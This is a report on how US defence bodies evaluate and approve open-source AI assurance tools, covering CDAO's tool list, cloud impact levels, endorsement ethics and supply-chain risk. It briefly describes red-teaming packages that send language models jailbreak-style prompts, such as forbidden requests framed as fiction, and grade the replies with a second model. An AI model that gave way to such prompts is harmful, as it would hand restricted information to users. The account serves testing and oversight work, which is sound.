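# Approving open-source AI safety and assurance tools for use in defence environments

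## The tools, the networks and the people who decide

An AI assurance tool is software for testing, explaining, attacking, documenting or monitoring an AI system to judge whether it is safe and reliable. Many of these tools are open source, so anyone may read, use, change and redistribute the code under its licence. Armed forces use the same free packages as universities and companies. Several people have to make separate decisions before such a package runs on a military system. An entry in an official catalogue does not replace those decisions, and the US Responsible AI Toolkit, for instance, carries a disclaimer of endorsement.

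The United States has published the most about how this works. The US Department of Defense (the Department), which has also used the title Department of War since September 2025, had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. That count comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. All of these uses need testing. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a 2024 briefing by the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), lists testers' lack of AI expertise and the difficulty of moving tools between the Department's many computing environments among the main problems.

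### Kinds of assurance tool

An evaluation harness is the simplest kind of tool. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tests a language model on benchmark tasks that the user chooses. It turns each question into a prompt, compares the model's answer with the reference answer, and gives a score for each task with an estimate of the statistical error.

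Robustness testers measure how far performance falls when the inputs get worse. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox takes in a trained model and some correctly labelled inputs, then computes small changes that push the model into mistakes. One of its simplest attacks on an image classifier is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

where x is the original image, L is the model's error on it, and the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises that error. The number ε caps the change, usually at a level that a person would not notice. The output is a set of altered images, and the tester compares the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the originals. Not all bad inputs come from an enemy, of course. The Natural Robustness Toolkit, which the software company Kitware built, simulates what a real sensor does to a picture.

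Kitware also develops the XAI Toolkit, an explanation library. It takes an image and a model's prediction and produces a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the image that most affected the prediction. Some of its methods need only the model's outputs, and work by covering one patch of the image after another and recording how much the prediction changes. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes a plan to join the two toolkits, so that a saliency map could help explain why a model failed on a degraded image.

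A bias checker compares error rates between groups. Fairlearn, a Python package that began at Microsoft, takes a model's predictions, the correct answers and a column recording each case's group, and reports the error rate for each group and the gap between groups. Red-teaming tools attack a system to find its weak points. NVIDIA's garak takes a connection to a language model and a selection of attack prompts, and produces a log of the replies with a failure rate for each family of attack. A run-time monitor checks a system after deployment. Evidently compares a reference sample of data with a recent batch from the live system and reports which variables have drifted.

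Most of these tools test only the model. CDAO divides AI testing into four parts: the model alone, the model inside a system, the people working with it, and the whole capability on realistic missions. Its own collection of test software, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), covers only the first part, and CDAO chose to begin with image classification and object detection. JATIC includes the XAI Toolkit, the Natural Robustness Toolkit and a package that writes test reports in PowerPoint. A model that scores well on JATIC's test tools still has to go through the other three parts of testing.

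### Open-source code and where it comes from

The Department of War's current instruction on software, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September 2026 and applies to nearly all the software the Department runs. It does not cover software that the Department develops with research and prototype money, unless that software moves into acquisition or operational use. The instruction defines open-source software as software whose human-readable source code is available for users to study, reuse, modify and redistribute. It directs the military services and defence agencies to turn to freely licensed open-source software before they buy a proprietary product or a commercially supported version of an open-source one, so it favours tools like the ones above.

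Almost all open-source tools rely on other people's packages, known as dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. Package repositories store these packages online. The main one for Python is the Python Package Index, where anyone with an account may publish. A single install command fetches the tool and all its dependencies, often dozens of packages from people the user has never heard of. Unless the user fixes the version numbers, the same command may fetch different code a month later. An official who approves a tool is in effect approving all its dependencies too, and the Department requires its components (the services, agencies and other large bodies) to weigh the security and licence terms of every part.

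### From a research laptop to a network with no way out

The same tool carries different risks on different machines. On a researcher's laptop with an ordinary internet connection and only public data, installing it takes a minute. A malicious dependency could steal passwords or wreck the laptop, which would be bad, but the damage would be contained.

Many defence systems now run in commercial clouds. For these, the Department sorts information into four impact levels by how sensitive it is and how much harm its loss or corruption would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the security rules for those clouds, defines the levels in its *Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide* (2025). The numbering has gaps because DISA merged levels 1 and 3 into their neighbours, as Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a cloud vendor's guide to the current edition,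 explains.

| Impact level | Information | Usual connection for Department users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | The internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy protects | NIPRNet, the Department's unclassified network |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified data from national security systems | NIPRNet |
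| 6 | Classified information up to SECRET | SIPRNet, the Department's SECRET network |

These levels apply only to cloud services, so a laptop or a server on a ship does not have one. Information classified above SECRET falls under other rules.

At levels 4 and 5 the main worry becomes leaked information rather than damage. An assurance tool reads the inputs and outputs of the system under test, and some tools send them to an outside service for processing. If the system handles controlled information, sending it to that service is a breach. The tool also sits close to other Department systems, so a flaw in it may give an intruder a way to reach them.

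A SECRET network has no ordinary route to the internet, which makes leakage over the network much harder. But the tool's output now needs protection too, because a log of the prompts that defeat a military language model would be useful to an adversary.

Some networks have no outside connection, either because of their classification or because they serve a unit in the field. The usual install command fails on these networks, so someone has to download the tool and all its dependencies elsewhere, check them and carry them across on approved media. They have to repeat this for every update, so a security fix that reaches an internet-connected laptop overnight may take weeks to reach a disconnected machine. Any feature that calls an online service will not work.

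### The people

The program manager runs the effort to buy or build a system and is responsible for its cost, schedule and performance. The manager's team usually picks the tools for testing the system, so it also tends to make the suitability determination, which is the judgement that a component fits the need and carries acceptable risk.

The Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, sets rules that every program must follow. She approved the September software instruction, and her office defines the formats in which programs must supply their security evidence.

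The authorizing official, a senior person, decides whether a system may run by granting or refusing an authorization to operate (ATO), the formal acceptance of the risk of running that system in a given environment. The official is then accountable for that risk. Other approvals inform this decision but do not replace it. For example, DISA publishes guides for configuring particular products securely, but warns that the existence of a guide "does not equate to DOD approval" to buy or use the product.

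Developmental testers look for faults while engineers are still building the system, and operational testers judge whether it works for real users on realistic missions. The Department now tells operational testers to accept the output of automated tests as evidence, provided that somebody has validated it and that it reflects operational conditions closely enough. These conditions matter a great deal when the automated test is a free package from the internet.

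CDAO writes AI policy and guidance and supplies shared tools, but it makes none of these decisions for a particular program. According to GAO, the components carry out the guidance. The Department created the office in December 2021 to succeed its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and at first its head reported directly to the deputy secretary, the Department's second-in-command. On 14 August 2025, the deputy secretary made the office part of the research and engineering under secretary's organisation (CDAO, 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". It quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the earlier centre, as saying that the troops would conclude that AI was not a priority. Supporters expected the move to bring AI from the laboratory to the field faster.

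The research under secretary already sets policy on developmental testing and on software assurance, meaning justified confidence that software works as intended and is free of exploitable flaws. Under the new reporting line, the office that supplies test tools has the same superior as the office that writes many of the rules for judging them. Since January 2026 the under secretary's office has also housed a "barrier removal SWAT team", according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The team may waive requirements that do not come from statute and may take delays to the deputy secretary. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named authority to operate and testing among the barriers. An authorizing official who holds up a tool now faces more pressure than a few years ago.

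The office also became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), though the tools and guidance it published earlier carry the name CDAO. Its programs continue and the existing rules on AI still apply. But Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website names only two of its officials, so outsiders may not be able to learn from it who is responsible for a published tool.

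### One tool and four questions

Suppose a tester installs an open-source Python package for red-teaming language models from the Python Package Index and points it at the model under test. The package sends that model a long series of attack prompts, such as requests for forbidden information presented as fiction. It then passes each reply to a second language model, the scoring model, with a description of what counts as a harmful answer. Finally, it reports the share of attacks that succeeded.

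Anyone who wants to use this package on a defence system needs answers to four questions:

- Is it suitable for the job?
- Is it secure?
- May it run here?
- Can its results be believed?

Suppose a program office wants to test a chatbot that answers mechanics' questions from controlled technical manuals, in a cloud at impact level 4. The program manager's team likes the package because its attacks fit the need, its maintainers are active and its licence is permissive. Security reviewers scan the code and its dependencies and find no known flaws, so both groups are in favour of using it.

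The authorizing official still refuses. The scoring model runs on a commercial company's servers, so every reply, including passages from the manuals, would leave the Department's cloud. The September instruction forbids software teams from putting non-public information into a generative AI service unless the service runs on the Department's own systems and has approval. DISA has already authorized the cloud, but it still requires a customer who builds an application on a cloud service to prepare a separate assessment of that application, and the customer's own authorizing official must accept the risk.

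So the team swaps in a smaller scoring model that runs inside the cloud, and the official agrees. The package sends 1,000 attacks and reports 40 harmful replies, a success rate of 4 per cent. Then a tester reads 100 of the 960 replies that the scoring model passed as safe, and finds 10 harmful ones. At that rate the model missed about 96, which puts the true success rate at about 14 per cent, though with so small a sample anything from about 9 to 21 per cent is plausible. The switch to the smaller model, which the team made to get the package authorized, may have caused the error. A code scan would not have caught it, because the code worked as intended.

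Conversely, a researcher with a laptop, a public manual and the original scoring model might get results that closely match a check by hand. The authorizing official would still have good reason to keep that version of the package out of the Department's cloud.

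## Whether listing a tool endorses it

A tester who needs a red-teaming package and does not know the field will probably start from a list. In US defence, the obvious one is in CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, which combines a long questionnaire about an AI project with a searchable catalogue of tools that help to answer it. The catalogue, CDAO's *RAI Tools List*, names about 70 tools, most of them open source. A notice on the list states that inclusion is neither an endorsement nor an approval, and that Department staff "should still go through normal approval processes" before using an open-source tool from outside the Department.

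The view that the list is an endorsement and the notice only a legal formality is partly right. CDAO employs people who know about AI testing, those people chose the tools, and the questionnaire sends users to them. How far the view holds depends on how tools get onto the list and on what counts as an endorsement.

### From a question to a tool

The toolkit came out of the Department's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which set out 64 pieces of work. CDAO circulated a document version among Department staff in September 2023, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, and opened an interactive version to the public that November. The launch announcement, CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), describes a voluntary process. According to the toolkit's introduction, CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, the toolkit has no legal or policy authority of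 its own.

The questionnaire is called the SHIELD Assessment, after six activities: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate, log for traceability, and detect through continuous monitoring. For the mechanics' chatbot, the team begins by gathering the laws, policies and ethical principles that apply. It then writes "statements of concern", short summaries of a risk or an opportunity that it will track for the life of the project. One might be that a user could trick the chatbot into giving a dangerous repair procedure.

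Next the team turns that worry into something it can measure, such as the share of attack prompts that produce a dangerous answer. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists the questions for this stage, which are how the team will detect errors, whether some errors matter more than others, and whether the team can stop the system or roll it back. The team then reduces the risk, measures again, files the paperwork and monitors the system once it is in use.

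In the slides *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*, Brooks, the Department's lead scientist for responsible AI tools, explains that parts of the assessment link users to relevant entries in the tool database. Users can also search the database directly and filter it by ethical principle, project stage, role and discipline.

CDAO gives the example of a team working on object detection and tracking that wants to follow the Department's principle that AI should be governable. Part of that principle is the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. One way to do this is to estimate how competent the model is on a given input, so the toolkit offers tools that measure the model's uncertainty or flag inputs unlike its training data. The example moves from a principle to an activity, then to a kind of tool, and only then to an installable product.

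CDAO's authority on AI ethics supports the early steps. It matters much less at the last one, where CDAO only needs to judge that a given product is an example of the right kind of tool. The office describes the entries as "illustrations of the kinds of tools that should be used" for each activity. The "should" applies to the kind of tool, so a team that measures its attack success rate with an unlisted package has followed the toolkit equally well. The same is true of the questions labelled "gate", which a team should settle before it moves to the next stage of the project but can answer with any adequate tool.

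To build the list, CDAO staff used the ethical principles to work out which classes of tool a project would need, and this also showed them where no tool existed. They looked for what the introduction calls "the leading tools" through market research on commercial, government and open-source products and a survey of tools in fiscal year 2022. Neither the introduction nor Brooks's slides describe anyone installing the tools, scanning their code or comparing two of them on the same data, so "leading" seems to mean well known and well regarded.

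### The list in late 2026

CDAO still offers the toolkit, and now presents it as a self-evaluation resource aligned with the Department of War's AI ethical principles, available at impact levels 2 and 5. Three years after its launch, it remains a "minimum viable product", meaning a first version with just enough features to be useful. On the web app's home page, CDAO has changed the meaning of RAI from "Responsible AI" to "Reliable AI".

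The official meaning of responsible AI has also changed. According to GAO's summary, the defence secretary's January 2026 AI strategy ties the term to using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The 2020 principles behind the toolkit instead cover human judgement, unintended bias, traceability, reliability and the ability to switch a system off. CDAO still bases the assessment on those principles, so for now the tools keep their places in it.

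In December 2024, CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a second list, for generative AI. It has the same structure as the 2023 list, with new and modified questions and 33 additional tools. It opens with a screening guide that helps a team decide whether generative AI suits the job. A package that attacks language models, like the one in the running example, fits this list better than the 2023 one.

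CDAO planned to fold the generative AI material into the web app "in the near future". Users of the app now choose a project type, and CDAO adapts the questions and tools to that choice. This is consistent with a merger but does not prove that the app now includes all 33 tools. A vendor or colleague who describes a package as "on the CDAO list" could mean the 2023 list, the 2024 additions, or whatever the app shows today for one type of project, so it is worth asking which.

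### Five things an official can do with a tool

Much of the confusion about lists comes from running together five acts that have different consequences.

| Act | What it consists of | Who can do it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning | Naming the tool | Anyone | People know that it exists |
| Recommending | Advising someone to use it for some job | Anyone, though the advice is worth more from a person who has used it | A reason to try it first |
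| Endorsing | Putting an office's standing behind the claim that the tool is good | An official, within the ethics rules | Readers may trust the tool because they trust the office |
| Approving | Deciding that the tool meets a stated requirement | The person or office to whom a rule gives that decision | One requirement is out of the way, for that version and purpose |
| Authorizing | Accepting the risk of running a system that contains the tool | The authorizing official | The system may run in that environment |

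A recommendation becomes an endorsement when the person making it speaks for an office. A tester who tells a colleague over lunch to try a package is only recommending it, but if the head of CDAO gives the same advice in a signed memo, the Department has endorsed it.

Recommending a tool and authorizing its use are separate acts, and neither requires the other. An authorizing official may authorize a system that contains a package nobody in government has ever recommended, and a package that many in the Department admire may fail its security review.

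Approving or authorizing a tool is a deliberate decision by someone who has the power to make it and is accountable for it. But an office can endorse a tool without meaning to, because endorsement includes conduct that people reasonably read as a statement that the tool is good. A disclaimer cannot fully prevent this.

The notice on CDAO's list is correct that listing a tool does not approve or authorize it. This would be true even without the notice, because CDAO does not make those decisions for other people's programs. Some official lists do record an approval, along with its scope and the office responsible, but CDAO's list includes neither. The notice's disclaimer of endorsement is evidence of what CDAO intends, but readers also have to look at what CDAO does to judge whether it endorses the tools.

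### The argument that the list endorses anyway

The argument is that an expert office selected these tools, and its assessment steers users towards them. Readers infer from this that the tools are good, and CDAO almost certainly knows that they do. On this argument, the list therefore vouches for the tools, and the disclaimer is a formality.

The claim about selection is true, but it supports less than it seems to, because CDAO selected for coverage of its principles and for prominence in the market. A listing is still some evidence of quality. Suppose that one red-teaming package in four is good enough for a given job, and that market research picks up 60 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the poor ones. Out of 100 packages, the list would then hold 15 good ones and 15 poor ones, so a listed package would have an even chance of being good enough, against one in four for a package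 picked at random. The numbers are invented, but it is fairly safe to conclude that a listing is a decent reason to consider a package and not enough to approve it without further evaluation.

Market research is almost useless for checking some properties of a tool. For example, it will not show that a dependency four levels down has a hidden back door, or that a scoring model marks one in ten harmful answers as safe. Popular packages may get more scrutiny from other programmers, but they are also better targets for attackers.

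The best reason to think that listing a tool endorses it is that the listing steers users to it. A plain directory leaves readers to search for themselves, whereas SHIELD gives a team a named package when it has a problem and a deadline. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* calls the open-source tools "a starting point", but people who are short of time often look no further. A category with six tools at least leaves the user to choose, but when a category has only one, recommending that kind of tool is almost the same as recommending the product.

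Nobody seems to have measured whether defence users take a listing as an endorsement. It's a plausible guess that they do, and CDAO's own wording makes it more plausible. CDAO promises "an array of tools supported by the Department of Defense" in the toolkit's introduction, then warns further down the same page that nobody should see inclusion as an endorsement. A careful reader can reconcile the two, perhaps by taking "supported" to refer to the tools that the Department meant to build itself, but a hurried reader will remember the first. And when somebody pastes the name of a tool into an email, the warning isn't included.

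The risk grows when people outside the team that filled in the assessment read it. Users can export their answers, and CDAO suggests that the resulting documents will help in legal and authorization-to-operate reviews. The documents can also serve projects under the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires plans for consistency with the AI ethical principles. The chatbot team might write in its export, "Attack success rate 4 per cent, measured with a package from the CDAO tools list." This accurately reports what the team did, but a reviewer who does not know how CDAO compiled the list may well conclude that CDAO checked the package, and ask fewer questions about a figure that was wrong by a factor of more than three. The team could prevent this by recording what it checked itself and not mentioning CDAO.

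The argument therefore shows that a listing is more than a mention. CDAO recommends kinds of tools outright and, by directing users to particular examples, weakly recommends those examples for a first look. The argument does not show that CDAO vouches for their quality, because CDAO has published no finding about it. Some readers will rely on the listing anyway. Their reliance does not justify treating the listing as a test result, but it is a good reason to fix the phrase about supported tools and to print the notice on every export.

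### What the ethics rules forbid

Federal ethics law probably explains some of CDAO's caution. The *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* (eCFR, 1992) bars federal employees from using public office to endorse any product, service or enterprise, unless those rules or another law or regulation permit it (5 CFR 2635.702). There are two main exceptions. An agency may promote a product where a statute gives it that task. It may also document that something complies with the agency's requirements or standards, or recognise an achievement under an official awards programme.

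*Endorsing Organizations, Products, or Persons*, an archived page from the Office of Government Ethics, gives one example of a prohibited endorsement and one of a permitted statement. A member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission may not appear in a television commercial to praise a blender from her former employer and state that the commission has found it safe. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency may sign a letter confirming that an oil company's refineries meet federal air quality standards, even knowing that the company routinely shows such letters in its commercials. Both companies would get good publicity, but the letter reports an assessment against a published standard, which is part of the agency's work.

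The endorsement rule would not stop a Department office from testing a red-teaming package against a written requirement and publishing the result, whatever the package's makers later did with it. Ethics law therefore would not explain any lack of test results in CDAO's list.

The Department's Joint Ethics Regulation also covers implied endorsement. *Explaining ethics of endorsements* (Brock, 2009), an Air Force legal office's guide for staff, reports that Department employees acting officially may neither state nor imply endorsement of a non-federal product, nor use their organisation's name to suggest it. In Brock's example, a service member who buys a car and poses for a photograph beside it in uniform breaks the rule even without praising the car. The Defense Health Agency's *2025 DHA Annual Ethics Training* (2025) still tells staff not to use their position, or allow others to use it,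 to endorse a non-federal entity or its products.

In its guidance for units with websites, the U.S. Air Force warns that even a link may create an appearance of endorsement, though it may not count as actual praise. Its remedy is to link only where doing so serves the mission, and then to link to all generally available sites that would serve the mission equally well.

CDAO is not part of the Air Force, but the same Joint Ethics Regulation covers both. Judged by that guidance, a list of 70 tools under many headings is much safer than a page that names one. Some risk remains, because CDAO describes the list as incomplete, and the maker of an equally good package that was left out might feel unfairly treated. A prominent statement that the entries are only illustrations is the natural way to address this.

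The rule covers any product, including free software, and the company behind a free package often has something else to sell. NVIDIA, for example, gives away garak and makes its money from chips. Tools that the Department builds for itself are different, because the Joint Ethics Regulation is concerned with non-federal products. CDAO's first notice reflects this by applying only to open-source tools from outside the Department. A second disclaimer, in capital letters, covers every tool on the list.

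These rules govern how officials behave, and an employee who breaks them may face discipline. They have no bearing on whether software works. They do not stop officials from using a product, or a tester from stating in a test report that one package found more failures than another. A program manager who avoids saying which tool worked better, for fear of endorsing it, has misunderstood the rules.

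### Civil catalogues, and a warning from 2023

Two well-known civilian lists select tools in quite different ways but carry similar disclaimers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, runs a Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI. Developers and third parties submit the entries, and the OECD says it does not endorse them.

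The wording around the entries is still favourable. The header on each page describes the tools as designed to help people develop and use AI that is trustworthy, fair, robust and safe. The description below it can read like an advertisement. OECD's *RAI Toolkit*, which is unrelated to CDAO's toolkit despite the name, says that most governance frameworks do not show organisations how to produce evidence about a particular system, and that "this toolkit closes that gap". It is unclear whether it does. The same header appears above OECD's *Google Responsible AI Toolkit*, so a large company's guidance and a little-known product have the same introduction.

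Britain's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, launched by the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in June 2023, collects case studies, whereas the other two collect tools. In each case study, an organisation describes how it used a technique on a real system, and the portfolio relates the account to the government's principles for regulating AI. The government disclaims endorsement here too and presents the cases as a sample of the options. Unlike CDAO's list, the portfolio tells readers how someone has used a technique, though the user is often the company that sells it.

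The argument from expert selection is therefore much weaker for the OECD catalogue and the British portfolio, where the entrants put themselves forward. It is strongest for CDAO, whose staff sought out and chose the tools. Readers could easily miss this difference because the three disclaimers are nearly identical.

In December 2023, the World Privacy Forum, a US research group, showed what can go wrong when official bodies pass on methods without checking them. For *Risky Analysis*, Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon reviewed 18 AI governance tools from governments and international organisations, counting guidance, scoring systems and technical frameworks as tools. In 38 per cent of them, they found measures that the research literature had already shown to be unreliable or unsuitable for the purpose.

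One such measure was the four-fifths rule from US employment law, under which a group may be suffering discrimination if its hiring rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Kaye and Dixon objected to using this rough screen for hiring in one country as a general test of whether an AI system is fair. They also criticised reliance on SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's individual predictions. Both feed the model altered inputs and measure how the output changes. The explanation is misleading if the model behaves differently on these artificial inputs than it does on real ones.

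The survey covered only eighteen tools and is now three years old, so its 38 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold for CDAO's list. The kind of mistake it found does apply, though. Official bodies had lent their names to methods because they were well known, and CDAO's market research selected for roughly the same quality. The code was not broken or malicious in any of the survey's cases.

### Who can keep the list current

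A list of open-source software goes out of date quickly. Maintainers lose interest, companies change licences, researchers find flaws, and better packages appear. CDAO promised that the toolkit would be a "living document" and that the Department's responsible AI team or its Responsible AI Working Council would replace many of the open-source entries with their own tools. GAO examined the condition of both bodies in its October 2026 review.

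The team is the Responsible AI Division, which had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring that followed the office's 2025 move, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organising meetings. The council had resumed meeting by the time of the review, but it had no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. Of the 64 pieces of work in the 2022 plan, 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

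The list has about 100 tools, counting the original entries and the generative AI additions. If someone spent half a day on each, four times a year, checking that the project is still maintained, that its licence has not changed and that no serious flaw has emerged, the work would take about 200 days a year. That is nearly one full-time job in a division of three people that serves the whole Department. Software could do much of this checking, since release dates and known flaws are public, but deciding whether a tool still suits the question that SHIELD attaches to it requires a person who understands both.

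There is also a gap in responsibility for the list, because CDAO writes guidance and the components carry it out. Nobody in a component has the job of maintaining CDAO's list, and nobody at CDAO has to answer for how a component uses it. Components do seem to want this kind of help. Six of the ten that GAO surveyed said that sharing resources and good practice would make them better able to apply the responsible AI tenets.

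The Department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs, but it may not carry them out quickly. An earlier GAO recommendation, that CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the Department's AI workforce, was still open in September 2025, and the Department had told the auditors it needed more money to carry it out in full.

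Teams are also under little pressure from above to use the toolkit. The tenets it serves come from a 2021 memorandum, which is not a Department instruction, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, points out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The article also reports what officials on ten AI projects told GAO. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this may improve. Still, if some project teams don't know whether anyone will monitor their own system, it would be optimistic to assume that someone is monitoring the hundred packages on a voluntary list. A team that picks one of them should check for itself, on the day of the download, when the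 maintainers last released a version and which faults they have left open.

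## Judging whether an open-source tool is suitable

The program manager has to judge whether the red-teaming package is suitable before the chatbot team can use it. Department policy treats open-source software as a kind of commercial product, so officials should neither reject nor approve it just because its code is public.

### From the 2009 memo to the 2026 instruction

In *Clarifying Guidance Regarding Open Source Software (OSS)*, Wennergren (2009), the Department's acting chief information officer, set out to correct some officials' belief that the rules kept open-source software off military systems. A security control of the time restricted programs with little or no warranty, on the grounds that the government could not see or repair their code. Wennergren pointed out that the control did not forbid open-source software, because anyone can inspect and repair its code. Many open-source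 licences also let an organisation modify the code for its own use without publishing the changes. Other officials had thought that the Department had to publish any change it made, which would have ruled out classified uses.

Wennergren said that open-source software almost always meets the legal definition of commercial computer software, which federal law prefers. A program's market research should therefore include free open-source packages alongside paid products. He added that the program should choose the software that best meets its needs, whether or not it is open source.

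Sherman (2022), in *Software Development and Open Source Software*, replaced that memo and went further. His order of preference was "Adopt, Buy, Create", which means using existing government or open-source software first, buying a proprietary product second, and writing something new only if no existing software is adequate. He warned that rejecting software only because it is open source may conflict with the law's preference for commercial products and restrict competition. He said the main danger is that code maintained by outsiders may give an adversary a way into critical systems, and he listed six risk factors for managers to consider.

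The Department of War's September 2026 instruction keeps the preference for reuse and, in paragraph 3.5.i, covers nearly the same six factors. Sherman applied them to open-source software. The instruction applies them to every third-party component, so the maker of a paid red-teaming product now has to satisfy them too. Open-source components also undergo three further reviews because, in the Department's view, they carry governance and community risks that need analysis "beyond that for commercial products". This is slightly at odds with the older position that open-source software is a commercial product, but the two can be reconciled. Being legally classed as a commercial product determines whether a tool may compete, and the extra reviews compensate for the lack of a supplier under contract.

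The instruction does not cancel the 2022 memo. Department instructions normally list on the first page any document they replace, and this one lists none. The memo is also missing from the instruction's references. Sherman's guidance therefore seems to apply wherever the two do not conflict. A manager still needs it because the instruction contains neither his warning about blanket refusals nor his statement of who is responsible.

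### Who decides, and for which software

According to Sherman, program managers are ultimately responsible for the suitability of the off-the-shelf components in their programs and for reducing the risks to an acceptable level. They should consult their engineers, the authorizing official and their agency's chief information officer. If a manager lets a contractor choose components, the contract should make the contractor accountable for the choice. Otherwise the manager may discover shortly before the security review that nobody assessed a tool the contractor chose, such as a red-teaming package.

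The instruction assigns the assessment to the Department's components without naming an individual. It also directs them to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level and let small teams choose their own tools within the security rules. In practice, a tester can therefore choose the package, but the manager is accountable for it.

The Department requires assessors to address each risk factor but sets no pass mark or weights. Two managers could comply fully and still reach opposite decisions from the same evidence, so the written explanation is probably the most useful thing the assessment produces. A component that wants to skip a requirement has to request an exception through a Department portal.

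Early research is treated differently because the instruction excludes work paid for with research and prototype funds, from basic research to advanced prototypes. A laboratory that uses such funds to write a new attack method is outside the instruction's scope. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when the laboratory downloads the red-teaming package, since its developers did not use those funds to write it. Read literally, the instruction covers the package even though it excludes the prototype being tested.

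If mechanics start to rely on a prototype chatbot, the exclusion no longer applies, and somebody will have to assess components that the researchers chose years earlier without approval in mind. Researchers who hope their prototype will succeed can make that assessment much easier by recording the exact name, version and source of every package from the start.

### Six factors for any third-party component

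Suppose the red-teaming package has about 80 dependencies and four maintainers, two of whom work for the same start-up. Its last release was a month ago.

**Sustainment** covers a component's stability, activity and available technical support. The evidence is public: release dates, how long bug reports wait for an answer, how many people can publish a release, and whether any company sells support. The package does well today, but the chatbot may be in service for ten years. Sherman's remedies are commercial or in-house support, or a design that makes the component easy to replace. A test tool is easier to replace than part of the chatbot if the team keeps its attack prompts and results in a format that other tools can read. Even so, if the team changed tools, it could no longer compare this year's attack success rate with last year's.

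**Source trustworthiness** is about where the copy came from. Public repositories hold many packages with confusingly similar names. OSV's *MAL-2026-14177* (2026), an entry in an open database of flawed and malicious packages, flags a package called fast-glob-fast, which a programmer could easily mistake for fast-glob, a popular file-search tool. The chatbot team should follow the link from the project's own site and record the exact name. Sherman also tells managers to prepare for a sudden loss of trust in a repository, so the team needs its own copy.

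**Dependencies** bring the security risks and licence terms of every sub-component into the tool. The natural evidence for these is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of a piece of software's components. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners extended the recommended contents of an SBOM from top-level dependencies to dependencies at every depth, and added a licence field. Few open-source projects supply an SBOM, so the team will probably have to generate one.

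The tool loads or calls its scoring model separately, so an inventory of the 80 Python packages could still leave the model out, even though it affects every result. Another paragraph of the instruction covers the model by requiring software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to test software.

**Security posture** means verifiable evidence of how the developers handle security. Useful signs include a published way to report flaws, outside audits, and a record of past flaws showing when each was reported and fixed. A record of one serious flaw fixed in nine days is better evidence than a blank record, which may only mean that nobody looked. Scanning the code itself is a separate task.

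**Integrity protections** let a user detect tampering. A cryptographic signature shows that a release came from the holder of the project's key, but not that the holder is honest. A reproducible build goes further because anyone can compile the published source and check that the result is identical to the released file, with nothing added. If a package has signatures but no reproducible build, the team could build it from source and use that copy.

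**Foreign influence** is the potential for adversarial ownership, investment, contribution or control. Evidence includes the start-up's owners and investors, and the employers and locations of the people who can change the code. Some of this is hard to find, and people disagree about how much it matters.

### Three more reviews for open source

These reviews apply to any "non-trivial" open-source component, a term the instruction does not define. A team could reasonably call a ten-line helper function trivial, although small packages usually run with the same permissions as large ones. The red-teaming package is certainly non-trivial, so the reviews apply to it.

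Under **governance and control**, the assessor checks who leads the project and who may approve changes. The Department wants assessors to distinguish established foundations, such as Apache, from individuals and "small, unaudited groups". The four maintainers fall into the less favoured class. If any one of them can publish a release alone, an attacker who stole one password could compromise every user. The team can limit this risk by staying on a fixed version and reading the changes before upgrading.

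A foundation's backing does not guarantee that anyone is paid to work on a tool. Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026) reports that the Apache Software Foundation took in about $2.4 million in 2024, less than 1 per cent of the Linux Foundation's income. The article summarises a paper by six authors for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. They worry mainly that AI has made it easy to write and submit code, while people still have to judge it.

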